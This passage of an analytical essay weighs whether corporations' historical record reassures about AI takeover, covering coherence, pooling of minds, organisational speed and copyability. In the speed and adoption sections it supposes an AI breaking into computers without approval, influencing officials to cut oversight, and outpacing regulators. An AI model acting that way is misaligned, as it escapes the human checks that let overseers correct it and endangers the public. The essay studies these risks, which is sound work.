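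It is harder to say whether the aim belonged to the companies or to the people who ran them. Few employees would have described their purpose as keeping smokers from learning that cigarettes were killing them. A lawyer could think of the job as limiting liability, and a scientist could think of it as research. On appeal, the companies objected that the judge had inferred an intent to deceive by combining what different employees knew. The appeals court did not need to decide whether a company can have that kind of intent, because it found enough evidence that executives had known the statements were false or had not cared whether they were true. The tobacco papers are therefore evidence of a lasting aim that few members would have admitted in public, but not of an aim that no member held. The workers' vote on their pay does show that a group could act on a conclusion that no member held.

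### How much agency the corporate argument needs

Grace's argument, which substitutes corporations for AI systems, works even if corporations have only modest agency. The tobacco companies met Jenner and Treutlein's loose test of goal-directedness for decades. If that much agency were enough to make a powerful system seize control, corporations should pose the same kind of threat.

Treating the corporate record as evidence that AI is safe requires a closer likeness between corporations and AI. List came close to asserting one when he suggested that a group agent is a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware, since both combine information from many sources and must keep their beliefs consistent as they revise them. He also proposed that regulators allow a powerful company or an autonomous AI system into high-stakes work only if it can answer for what it does or,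 for an AI, if its legal representatives can.

But List also pointed out that an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input, whereas a company cannot act unless some of its members do. Most of what makes companies incoherent comes from those members, who disagree with one another, fear prison and care about things other than the firm. An AI might be incoherent too, but for other reasons.

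If corporations have not taken over partly because they never pursued any goal consistently enough, their record offers little reassurance about an agent that would. This objection assumes that AI systems will be much more coherent than companies, which has to be defended separately. The coherence theorems alone cannot establish this, because they do not determine which agents will meet their conditions. If advanced AI turns out to be about as incoherent as a large firm, the corporate record is more relevant. Even then, it would be reassuring about takeover but not about lesser harms, since the tobacco companies were coherent enough to deceive the public for half a century.

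Collective agents also differ in how coherent they are. Any organisation can adopt one of List and Pettit's remedies, giving a single person the last word, and a company with a dominant founder or a state with a dictator need not face the directors' dilemma. If incoherence were the main thing stopping collective agents from taking over, such companies and states should have come closest to doing so.

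## How far pooling many minds raises intelligence

A dictator or a dominant founder can keep an organisation consistent, but its ideas still have to come from people. How far it can outdo those people depends on how it combines their work. It can divide a task among specialists, choose the best of many suggestions, or average many judgements, but each method suits only some tasks.

### Dividing the work

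Dividing a task works when people can do the parts separately. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital was that Boeing can design a far better passenger plane than any one of its engineers could alone, because no engineer knows enough about engines, wings, metal fatigue and electronics. Miles made the same point about SpaceX's rockets, but added that specialists make an organisation superhumanly broad without making it superhumanly good at any one thing. The rocket's engine will be about as good as the best engine designers can make it.

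The board game Go cannot be divided among employees like this, because the fighting on one side of the board affects the other. Yudkowsky imagined a company of Microsoft's size trying to win at Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best players. He doubted that the company would have played much better than its strongest player, so it would have lost to the world champion.

Even when a task does divide, keeping everyone informed takes time. There are 45 possible pairs among ten people and 499,500 among a thousand. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West examined more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrank as the number of employees grew, which West blamed on bureaucracy. Profit per employee is a crude measure of intelligence, since a firm that opens more shops may lower it without becoming less intelligent. They also found that productivity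 in cities grows faster than population, so adding people doesn't always bring diminishing returns.

### Choosing the best of many ideas

Nobody can divide up the job of having a good idea, but a group can ask everyone for one and keep the best. Miles simulated this with a toy model. Suppose that the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a spread (standard deviation) of 20, so that about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If *n* people each make one independent suggestion and the group always picks the best, its expected score is

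100 + 20 × e(n), where e(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the likelihood that a given person's idea lies x spreads above the mean, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that everyone else's idea is worse. We multiply by *n* because any of the *n* people might have the best idea.

| People | Expected best idea | Approximation: 100 + 20 × √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 124 |
| 10 | 131 | 143 |
| 100 | 150 | 161 |
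| 1,000 | 165 | 174 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 235 |

The approximation in the last column shows why the gains slow down. The best of *n* ideas is usually about as good as an idea that comes along once in *n* tries. The chance that an idea lies more than t spreads above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n). The true chance is smaller by a factor of about 2.5t, so the approximation is too high. It gives more than twice the true gain for two people and is still about 5% too high for 8 billion. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urged people to stop using it unless *n* is "fantastically large". They recommended the score that an idea beats with probability 0.56/n, which is where the 228 comes from.

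In his video, Miles gave lower figures of 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. These fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12, not the 20 he stated, so he understated how much his model gains from choosing the best idea. He was right that the returns diminish. A thousand people reach 165 on average, but reaching 185 takes about 50,000 people and 205 takes more than 7 million.

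A large group is also more reliable than one person. By the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the standard deviation of the best of 1,000 ideas is only about 7. On a fairly bad day, the group's best idea still scores about 150, which one person reaches about once in 160 tries. Miles was happy to call such a team superintelligent, but he pointed out that it will never have an idea that no human could have. The 228 in the table is the score of the best idea that anyone on Earth would come up with.

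### Why real groups gain less

The model assumes that people's ideas are independent and that the group always recognises the best one. Miles thought both assumptions were too generous to companies.

Colleagues read the same reports and often had the same training, so when one of them misses something, the others probably miss it too. Let r be the correlation between the quality of their ideas, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The part of the quality that the ideas share raises or lowers them all equally, so choosing the best idea gains nothing from it, and the expected best falls to 100 + 20 × √(1 − r) × e(n). With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people reach about 146 instead of 165. Fewer than 60 people with unrelated ideas would do as well.

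Someone also has to pick the best idea. If a manager's estimates of the ideas have random errors with a spread of 20, the idea that looks best will often be one the manager has overrated, and its true quality will average about 146 for a thousand independent suggestions. With a spread of 60, it averages about 120. If the ideas have a correlation of 0.5 and the errors have a spread of 20, the chosen idea averages only about 126 for a thousand people, less than with ten independent people and a perfect judge.

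Judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, as Miles said, but telling from the blueprints that it will explode takes much the same skill as designing one that won't. So an organisation that can test its ideas cheaply, such as a shop chain that tries a new product in one town, needs less insight from its leaders than one that has to choose before seeing any results.

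Errors in judging ideas can also be worse than random, because some very good ideas look bad. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in one game surprised the commentators so much that one thought it was a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. Miles argued that a company playing Go would almost certainly never have made it. Even if an employee had suggested it, the people in charge would have rejected it, because good players had learned not to play there. Adding more people would have made it more likely that somebody proposed the move, without making the company more likely to play it.

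### Averaging judgements

Averaging people's guesses suits questions with numerical answers, such as how many cars a company will sell next year. If a hundred guesses each miss by about 20% in unrelated directions, their average will miss by about 2%, because independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares.

People can vote between two moves in Go, though they can't average them, and the same mathematics applies. If 5,000 people each have a 51% chance of picking the better move, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all copy the same adviser, the majority will be right as often as the adviser is.

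Companies could make more use of averaging. In an internal prediction market, employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and the betting price serves as a forecast. Yudkowsky noted on Arbital that extremely few companies have set one up, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. He also thought that nobody knows how to combine people's sense of strategy the way these markets combine their forecasts. A company's share price often falls just after the company does something stupid, which suggests outsiders could see the mistake. In his view, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executives.

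### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Microsoft staged a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, and anyone with an internet connection. Kasparov played White, and the public voted on Black's replies, at a pace of one move every two days. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended moves to the voters. By Microsoft's count, more than 58,000 people from over 75 countries voted over the game's four months.

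They did not vote independently. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, an account by two members of the World Team, put the vote at about 5,000 and said 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. A core of 10 to 20 people did the serious analysis on a bulletin board. The coach Irina Krush, who was 15, worked closely with them. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, and strong grandmasters began to send her their ideas. Her tenth move had never appeared in a recorded game, and the voters then followed her advice on every move until the 51st. Three years earlier, voters without such organisation had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

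Kasparov won in 62 moves and said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54. Krush and others on the bulletin board wanted to advance a pawn, which loses, while the other three coaches recommended queen moves that would have held the draw. The voters had good moves to choose from but picked the pawn move.

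The voting system had weaknesses too. One team member showed that he could cast 5% of the vote by himself, and four moves after the mistake, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation until voting had started.

Yudkowsky and Miles both cite the game as a sign that strategic skill does not add up across players. The physicist Michael Nielsen drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Kasparov versus the world*. None of the World's players was as strong as Kasparov, he wrote, yet together they played one of the strongest games in history. He took this as evidence that large groups can solve creative problems far too hard for any one member. Readers of his essay disagreed about how much the crowd had contributed. One chess player argued that a slow game helps the weaker side, who can look up openings and try out moves on a real board, and would have bet on three grandmasters together to beat Kasparov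 at that pace, even if each was clearly weaker than him. Another reader, who had voted in the game, was following only one coach, Krush, by the 18th move.

One game cannot settle this, and Kasparov had help from other strong players and a chess program, and he read the World Team's public discussions. Still, Krush and her correspondents raised the team well above the level she could have reached alone, which supports Nielsen. They nearly drew with the best player alive but did not surpass him, and another 50,000 voters would probably have added little.

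### Measuring the intelligence of groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever explains this "general intelligence". Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem.

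Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as general intelligence does in individuals. A group's score on this factor correlated only weakly (0.19) with the intelligence of its cleverest member. The factor predicted success at checkers much better (0.52) than the cleverest member's intelligence did (0.13, which could easily be chance). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

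This suggests that how people work together matters more than how clever their smartest member is. But Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, not with their best members working alone, so a high score on their factor does not mean that a group has superhuman ability.

Other researchers doubt that the factor exists. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed fourteen studies and found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but that every attempt by researchers unconnected with her had failed at least in part. In the pooled results, the factor correlated moderately (0.26) with performance on separate tasks. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06, although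 three earlier meta-analyses had put that figure at about 0.28. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. According to *High-performing teams*, a later test of the rival explanations, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) then combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how the group collaborated, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's make-up. Woolley was a co-author, so the study does not resolve the complaint about independent replication. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) went back to a dataset of the same size and found that a three-component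 model of memory, attention and reasoning fits it well.

The dispute matters more for choosing a project team than for the argument about corporations. The groups that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had at most six members, so the results may not carry over to a company of 10,000. Neither side reported a group that solved problems no individual could have solved.

### Hired skills and owned computers

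Benthall would say that all of this leaves out a large part of the organisation, its information technology. In his argument with Muehlhauser, who held that a superhuman agent must be good at nearly everything, he pointed out that many organisations already do AI research or pay others to do it. If they can raise money, they can buy computers and fund work that makes them cleverer. A critic replied under his post that intelligence means efficiently achieving many different kinds of goals, which takes more than great power. Benthall answered that most of the advantages people expect AI to have apply just as well to organisations, because organisations include their information technology.

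A company that cannot compose music can hire a composer, which addresses Muehlhauser's complaint about breadth. But hiring doesn't give a company more skill than the best person available has, and the company first has to recognise who that is.

Adding computers can raise a group's intelligence further. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, two years before tens of thousands of voters failed to beat him. Move 37 in Go was also played by a company's computer. If an organisation includes its machines, as Benthall said, corporations have already outplayed the best humans at chess and Go.

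This is a good objection to the claim that organisations can never be superhuman strategists, and it also weakens the corporate argument. The reassuring record comes from organisations in which people did the strategic thinking, and Miles simplified his comparison by assuming that companies did not use AI at all. An organisation whose strategy came from a machine that could out-think everyone in it would be much closer to the AI that people fear, and there is almost no history of such organisations.

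The better an AI's ideas, the less the limits of pooling would restrain it. A million copies of a system only as good as a human expert would be a lot like a very large corporation. The copies might gain less from pooling than human colleagues do, because their ideas would probably be more alike. But a system with better ideas than any person would not need to pool them. In Miles's model, one mind whose ideas average 170 does better than the best of a thousand ordinary people. Yudkowsky added that an AI might be able to enlarge a single mind, while a company can only hire more people.

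Taking over the world would require a large amount of varied work as well as strategy. Organisations can divide up work such as supplying an army or running thousands of factories, and large states and companies are already superhuman at it. Outwitting other governments is more like playing Go. Corporations and states have been about as good at it as their best strategists, provided that their leaders listened to them, and their opponents had clever people too.

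## Speed: why an organisation cannot react faster than its people

A company that had found the best possible strategy would still need time to agree on it and carry it out. Organisations can look very fast because they have high throughput, which is the amount of work a system finishes in a given time. A large bank, for example, processes more payments in a day than one clerk could in a lifetime. Latency is how long one piece of work takes to pass through the system, and it can be long even when throughput is high. A lorry full of hard disks moves more data in a day than most internet connections, but none of it arrives until the lorry does. Miles, who brought this distinction into the argument about corporations, compared a company to a disk in the post because it gets through a huge amount of thinking but is slow to respond.

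### Why a thousand workers are not a thousand times faster

Some steps in a task have to wait for others, however many people are available. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made this point about machines. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in a typical program did housekeeping, such as managing data, which had to happen in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This work alone would therefore limit a computer with many processors to five to seven times the speed of a computer with one.

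His paper contains no equations, but other people turned the idea into a formula and named it Amdahl's law. If *n* workers can share out a fraction *p* of a task, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If n workers can share a fraction p of a task, they need (1 − p) + p/n of the time one worker would take. When p is 95%, ten workers are about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred about 17 times, and a thousand about 19.6 times. No number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast, because the unshared 5% still takes a twentieth of the original time.

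The law assumes that the task stays the same size, but organisations usually hire people to do more. Suppose a thousand people finish a project in an hour, three minutes of which go on steps that only one person can work on at a time. One person working alone would need about 950 hours, so the group has about 950 times the throughput, but hiring more people cannot cut the project to less than three minutes. Similarly, a carmaker can build millions of cars a year and still need several years to design a new model.

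### Delay in a hierarchy

In an organisation, the steps that have to wait are often those where somebody combines other people's findings. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity and measured efficiency by the number of managers and the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

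Suppose head office wants the total sales of 1,000 shops, and a manager needs a minute to read one figure and add it to a running total. One manager takes 1,000 minutes. Five hundred managers can take two figures each and finish in two minutes, leaving 500 subtotals. Half the managers then each add another manager's subtotal to their own, which takes a minute and halves the number of subtotals. After nine such rounds, one manager has the total. The whole job takes 11 minutes, and hiring more managers cannot shorten it. A million shops would take only 21 minutes. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) gives the general result that the time needed to add up *n* numbers grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, no matter how many managers help.

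A question that only the chief executive can answer has to go up through the hierarchy, and the answer has to come back down. In a company where every manager has eight direct reports, each level is eight times as large as the one above it. Five levels below the chief executive hold about 37,000 people, so a company of 100,000 needs a sixth. If each level spends one working day on the question and another on the answer, the question reaches the top after six days and the answer comes back after twelve. The company could grow to almost 300,000 people before it needed a seventh level. With 20 reports per manager, it would need only four levels, but every manager would have much more to read.

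One day per level is only an assumption, since a manager can forward an urgent email in a minute or leave a dull one for a month. The model also ignores changes in the world while the message travels, which Van Zandt and Radner took into account. A manager reading a subordinate's summary is not reading fresh data, and they compared this to choosing between today's newspaper and someone's summary of the past five days' news. Today's paper can be worth more when conditions change very quickly. In one of their examples, a single manager should make each decision alone, even if extra managers cost nothing.

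Economists have long suspected that such delays limit the size of firms. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that coordination must pass through "a single brain", because every decision has to be compared with all the others. Van Zandt and Radner found that delay doesn't inevitably make large firms inefficient, because they can choose simpler decision rules. Whether size helped or hurt in their model depended on the statistical assumptions.

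Firms can avoid much of the delay by letting lower levels decide. A branch manager can act on local news the same day. But the manager cannot see what the other branches are doing, so a company that delegates a lot behaves less like one agent and more like many small ones. A takeover would need both speed and coordination, but a hierarchy of people has to trade one for the other.

### How fast people and machines work

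An organisation has levels because nobody at the top could take in everything that happens below. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how little a person can take in. It measures behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, is among the fastest activities in the survey.

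In a sense, the human mind handles much more information than this, since the eye's light-detecting cells alone can pass on more than a billion bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, because the same letter appears. This is the right measure for an organisation because its managers can use only what their colleagues manage to tell them. If each employee of the 100,000-person company wrote 100 words a day, a very fast reader who did nothing else for ten hours a day would need a month to get through one day's reports.

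Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. The *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, listed the speeds of the leading models in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a much faster service for a slightly older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on special chips. The table converts these speeds from tokens to words.

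| | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 |
| Recommended pace for a spoken presentation | 160 |
| Reading, converted from bits | 340–540 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (57 tokens a second) | 2,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra (62 tokens a second) | 2,800 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (83 tokens a second) | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode (up to 750 tokens a second) | 34,000 |
| Celeris-1, the fastest model listed (1,663 tokens a second) | 75,000 |

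The leading models therefore write about 16 to 23 times as fast as a presenter talks, and Ultrafast mode is about 200 times as fast. Fast models are often weaker. For example, K2 Horizon writes 681 tokens a second but scored 18 on the leaderboard's intelligence index, while the leader scored 59.

A model's writing speed overstates how quickly it reaches a good answer, because the strongest models reason at length first. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis reported that the top model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, took 41.5 minutes on average to finish a task. That may still be much faster than a person, but it is a long time in a financial market. A group of such models does avoid most of the waiting between colleagues. One copy can read another's thousand-word report almost at once, at any hour, so a six-level hierarchy of AI systems could pass a question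 up and down in minutes or hours, where the human one took twelve days.

### How long organisations take to decide

Researchers who have timed real decisions mostly found delays much longer than twelve days. David Hickson and his colleagues followed 150 major decisions in 30 British organisations and reported in 1986 that they took about a year on average, ranging from about a month to four years. In a 1989 study of eight American microcomputer firms, Kathleen Eisenhardt found that the quick firms made major strategic decisions in less than four months, while the slow ones took more than six months and often a year or longer. The quick teams used more information and weighed more alternatives at once, so the extra months did not make the slow firms' decisions more careful.

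Governments can take longer still. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, traced the history of 16 regulations. They took about four years on average, and one took nearly fourteen.

Emergencies shorten these times a great deal. President Kennedy learned of Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. Even then, one long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, who could have read it in about ten minutes. The two governments set up a direct line the next year.

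In the longer cases, much of the time goes to bargaining between departments, public comment periods required by law, and waiting for test results. These delays have little to do with how fast anybody reads. An AI with a single set of goals could skip the bargaining, but it might still have to wait for the test results.

### Deciding in advance, and deciding by machine

Organisations that need to act within seconds decide beforehand what to do. A fire brigade, for example, sends an engine without holding a meeting first. When a trained person following a rule would still be too slow, organisations have a machine follow it instead. Trading firms let programs buy and sell shares in thousandths of a second, and armies let air-defence systems track incoming missiles and recommend or launch a response.

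The danger is that the machine can then make mistakes faster than people can correct them. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. A technician installing new software for sending orders to the stock exchange failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held a disused program from years before, and the new software reused a setting that switched the old program on. When the market opened, the old program took customers' orders and kept buying and selling after they had been filled.

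In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. As the losses grew, engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and needed a rescue from investors within days.

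Missile defence leaves even less time. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The human check was still in place, but a minute was too short for it to do much good.

In both cases the machine was fast at one narrow job that people had defined in advance. Knight's program could not have decided to bribe a regulator or start a newspaper. A firm that automates in this way gets faster at a particular task, but its strategy still moves at the pace of its managers. General-purpose AI could speed up strategy too, and there is no recorded example of that in a corporation or state.

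### The margin that slowness leaves

Miles thought corporations are fairly controllable in large part because they are slow, which sometimes gives even a government time to step in. A company that wants to break the law on a large scale has to plan it, build whatever it needs and persuade staff to take part. This gives inspectors, journalists, courts and competitors time to notice and respond. An AI that planned and acted much faster would not give them that time.

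Regulators can fail to keep up even with a slow organisation. They did not stop the tobacco companies for half a century, even though the companies' deception moved slowly and their product was sold in every town. The public avoided worse because the harm built up gradually and courts could still act on it decades later. A slow opponent leaves time for a late correction only if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime, and a takeover is irreversible by definition.

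A faster AI could shrink this margin. If it planned 20 times as fast as a person, it would do 80 years' worth of planning while an agency spent four years writing a regulation. It would also work through nights and weekends, about four times the hours of an office week. But its speed matters less than its lead over the regulators and rival firms watching it. If they had equally fast AI systems, they could recover some of the lost margin, although a government that still needed four years to pass a rule would gain little from faster analysis. How large a lead rivals could tolerate depends on what the leader could do with it.

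### Whether AI has to wait as well

Amdahl's law applies to AI too, and people who doubt that AI will change the world quickly make a similar argument. Even when work is done entirely on computers, a faster model speeds up only part of it. OpenAI advertised Ultrafast mode as up to 14 times the standard speed. Er (2026) reported in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post from Cerebras, which makes the chips, that the model finished a set of office tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If the model was 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that something else, such as running other programs, took about 12% of the original time. Even a model that wrote instantly would then finish the tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard one.

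Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, described a similar delay. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had tracked down a driver fault with an AI's help. The fix was a single line, but finding it took 24 test patches and 18 restarts. An AI that generated text faster would not have sped up the restarts.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended this reasoning to society. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but to take effect over decades, mainly because benefits and harms come from putting AI to use, and use lags far behind invention wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They had examined about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple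 statistical methods that were decades old. One hospital tool for spotting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

They also contrasted AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars went onto more roads and collected better data, but this took over two decades because unsafe cars could not be allowed onto the roads to learn. They argued that gaining new scientific and social knowledge is difficult for the same reason, since drugs must be tested on patients and policies on populations, and societies will not allow those experiments to multiply quickly. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted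 for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Scott Alexander, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. The share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group was more interested in AI laboratories, governments and armed forces than in hospitals. Laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products, so little would delay them in using a new model to help build the next one.

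These figures don't contradict each other. Many doctors will ask a chatbot for a second opinion long before any hospital lets one prescribe, and a survey that counts anyone who has tried a tool is weak evidence of how much work depends on it. But the group has the stronger argument about takeover. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protects people from systems that cautious institutions must first adopt. It gives less protection from a system that is already running inside a laboratory, or from one that breaks into computers without waiting for approval.

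AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If people can learn from so little data, self-driving cars may have needed two decades because their learning was inefficient, and future AI might need far less time. This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that learning from the real world must be slow. By their first lesson, teenagers have about sixteen years' experience of how objects and people move. And even if more efficient learning can reduce the number of patients in a drug trial, a five-year survival result still takes five years.

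The two sides also disagree about AI research, which puts fewer patients and pedestrians at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the number of machine learning papers doubles in under two years, but doubted that ideas advance as fast, because researchers crowd into fashionable topics. They expected automation to increase gradually, with no sudden moment of self-improvement. The forecasters agreed, but argued that gradual change can still be steep, as Mount Everest is even though it has no sudden steps when measured a millimetre at a time.

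AI Futures Project added that once AI was far more capable than people, it could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It could not remove all of them, because concrete takes weeks to reach full strength whoever is in charge, and an AI that needed new factories or power stations would have to wait for them to be built. But most of the waits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe last because regulators, doctors and engineers insist on checking AI before they trust it, and a government that feared falling behind a rival could tell them to stop checking.

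## Copying and self-improvement: why a firm cannot multiply or redesign its best minds

A firm cannot make its people think faster, and although it can hire more people, it cannot copy the ones it has. A laboratory that wants a second brilliant chemist must find somebody nearly as good, teach them what the first chemist knows, and write down routines for the rest of the staff. Some of the first chemist's skill is lost at each step. No firm has ever had copyability, the ability to duplicate a capable mind exactly, quickly and cheaply.

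Recruits are often less able than they seemed, because employers cannot observe ability directly. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed decades of hiring research and found that structured interviews, among the best predictors available, had a correlation of only about 0.42 with later job performance. At that correlation, an employer should expect a candidate who interviews two standard deviations above average to perform less than one standard deviation above average.

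Training new experts takes up the time of existing ones, who cannot put everything they know into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that all the successful ones had been in touch with people who had already built one. Some of what those people passed on was knowledge they had not realised they had, such as how short a particular wire needed to be.

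Written routines work best where the job needs little judgement. McDonald's has more than 40,000 restaurants because it broke cooking into steps that a new employee can learn in days. It can copy a kitchen much more faithfully than it can copy the people who worked out how to run it.

### The plant General Motors could not copy

In 1982 General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, where more than a fifth of the workers were absent on a typical day. Two years later the plant reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota managed. Toyota took on mostly the same workers, with the same union. It sent several hundred of them to Japan for training and brought experienced Japanese staff to California to work beside them.

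Paul Adler, who studied NUMMI, reported that absenteeism fell to 3 or 4% and that by the end of 1986 productivity was about twice what it had been under General Motors. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported that a standard set of assembly tasks took 31 hours of labour at a General Motors plant in Massachusetts, 19 at NUMMI and 16 at the Toyota plant in Japan on which NUMMI was modelled. The Massachusetts plant also had three times as many assembly defects per car as either of the others.

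General Motors owned half of NUMMI and could study it as closely as it liked. In 1987 it tried to introduce NUMMI's way of working at its plant in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, a story the radio programme *This American Life* told in 2010. One manager had orders to photograph every square inch of NUMMI so that General Motors could make its own plants look the same. Van Nuys adopted NUMMI's work teams, but many workers saw them as a trick to cut jobs, and managers disliked losing their privileges. The company's engineers and suppliers, on whom the method also depended, carried on much as before. General Motors closed the plant in 1992, partly because of this failure and partly because sales of the sports cars it built were falling.

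Gabriel Szulanski found similar trouble on a larger scale in 1996, when he studied 122 attempts to transfer good practices within eight companies. The main obstacles were that the receiving unit lacked the background to absorb the practice, that nobody was sure why it worked, and that the two units got on badly. Lack of motivation mattered less than managers tended to assume.

Toyota managed to copy its system at Fremont, but it needed people who already knew the system. Those people could not teach anywhere else while they were in California.

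### Weak copying weakens selection

If firms copied themselves well, competition might improve them over generations, as natural selection improves animals. Incompetent firms would go bankrupt, and good ones would found more firms like themselves. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that this process is far too weak to explain much about corporations. He used an equation that the geneticist George Price had published in 1970, in its simplest form:

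change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is how many offspring something has compared with the average, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half the firms in an industry train their staff carefully, and these firms start 12 offshoots for every 10 that the others start. If every offshoot keeps its parent's habit, 12 of every 22 firms in the next generation, or 54.5%, will be careful. The equation gives the same rise, since the careful firms have a relative fitness of 12/11 and the covariance is 0.5 × 12/11 − 0.5 × 1, or about 0.045.

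Selection among companies works only if offspring inherit the selected characteristic. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of a company's personality comes from its leading officers, and that chief executives cannot split in two. A spin-off does inherit some of its parent's culture. But if great-great-grandchildren do not much resemble their great-great-grandparents, anything selection achieved more than four generations ago has been lost.

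A simple model illustrates how much imperfect copying matters. In each generation, selection raises the average quality of the surviving firms by 10 points, but their offshoots keep only part of the survivors' total advantage over an industry without selection.

| Share of the advantage that offshoots keep | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 59 | 90 |
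| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

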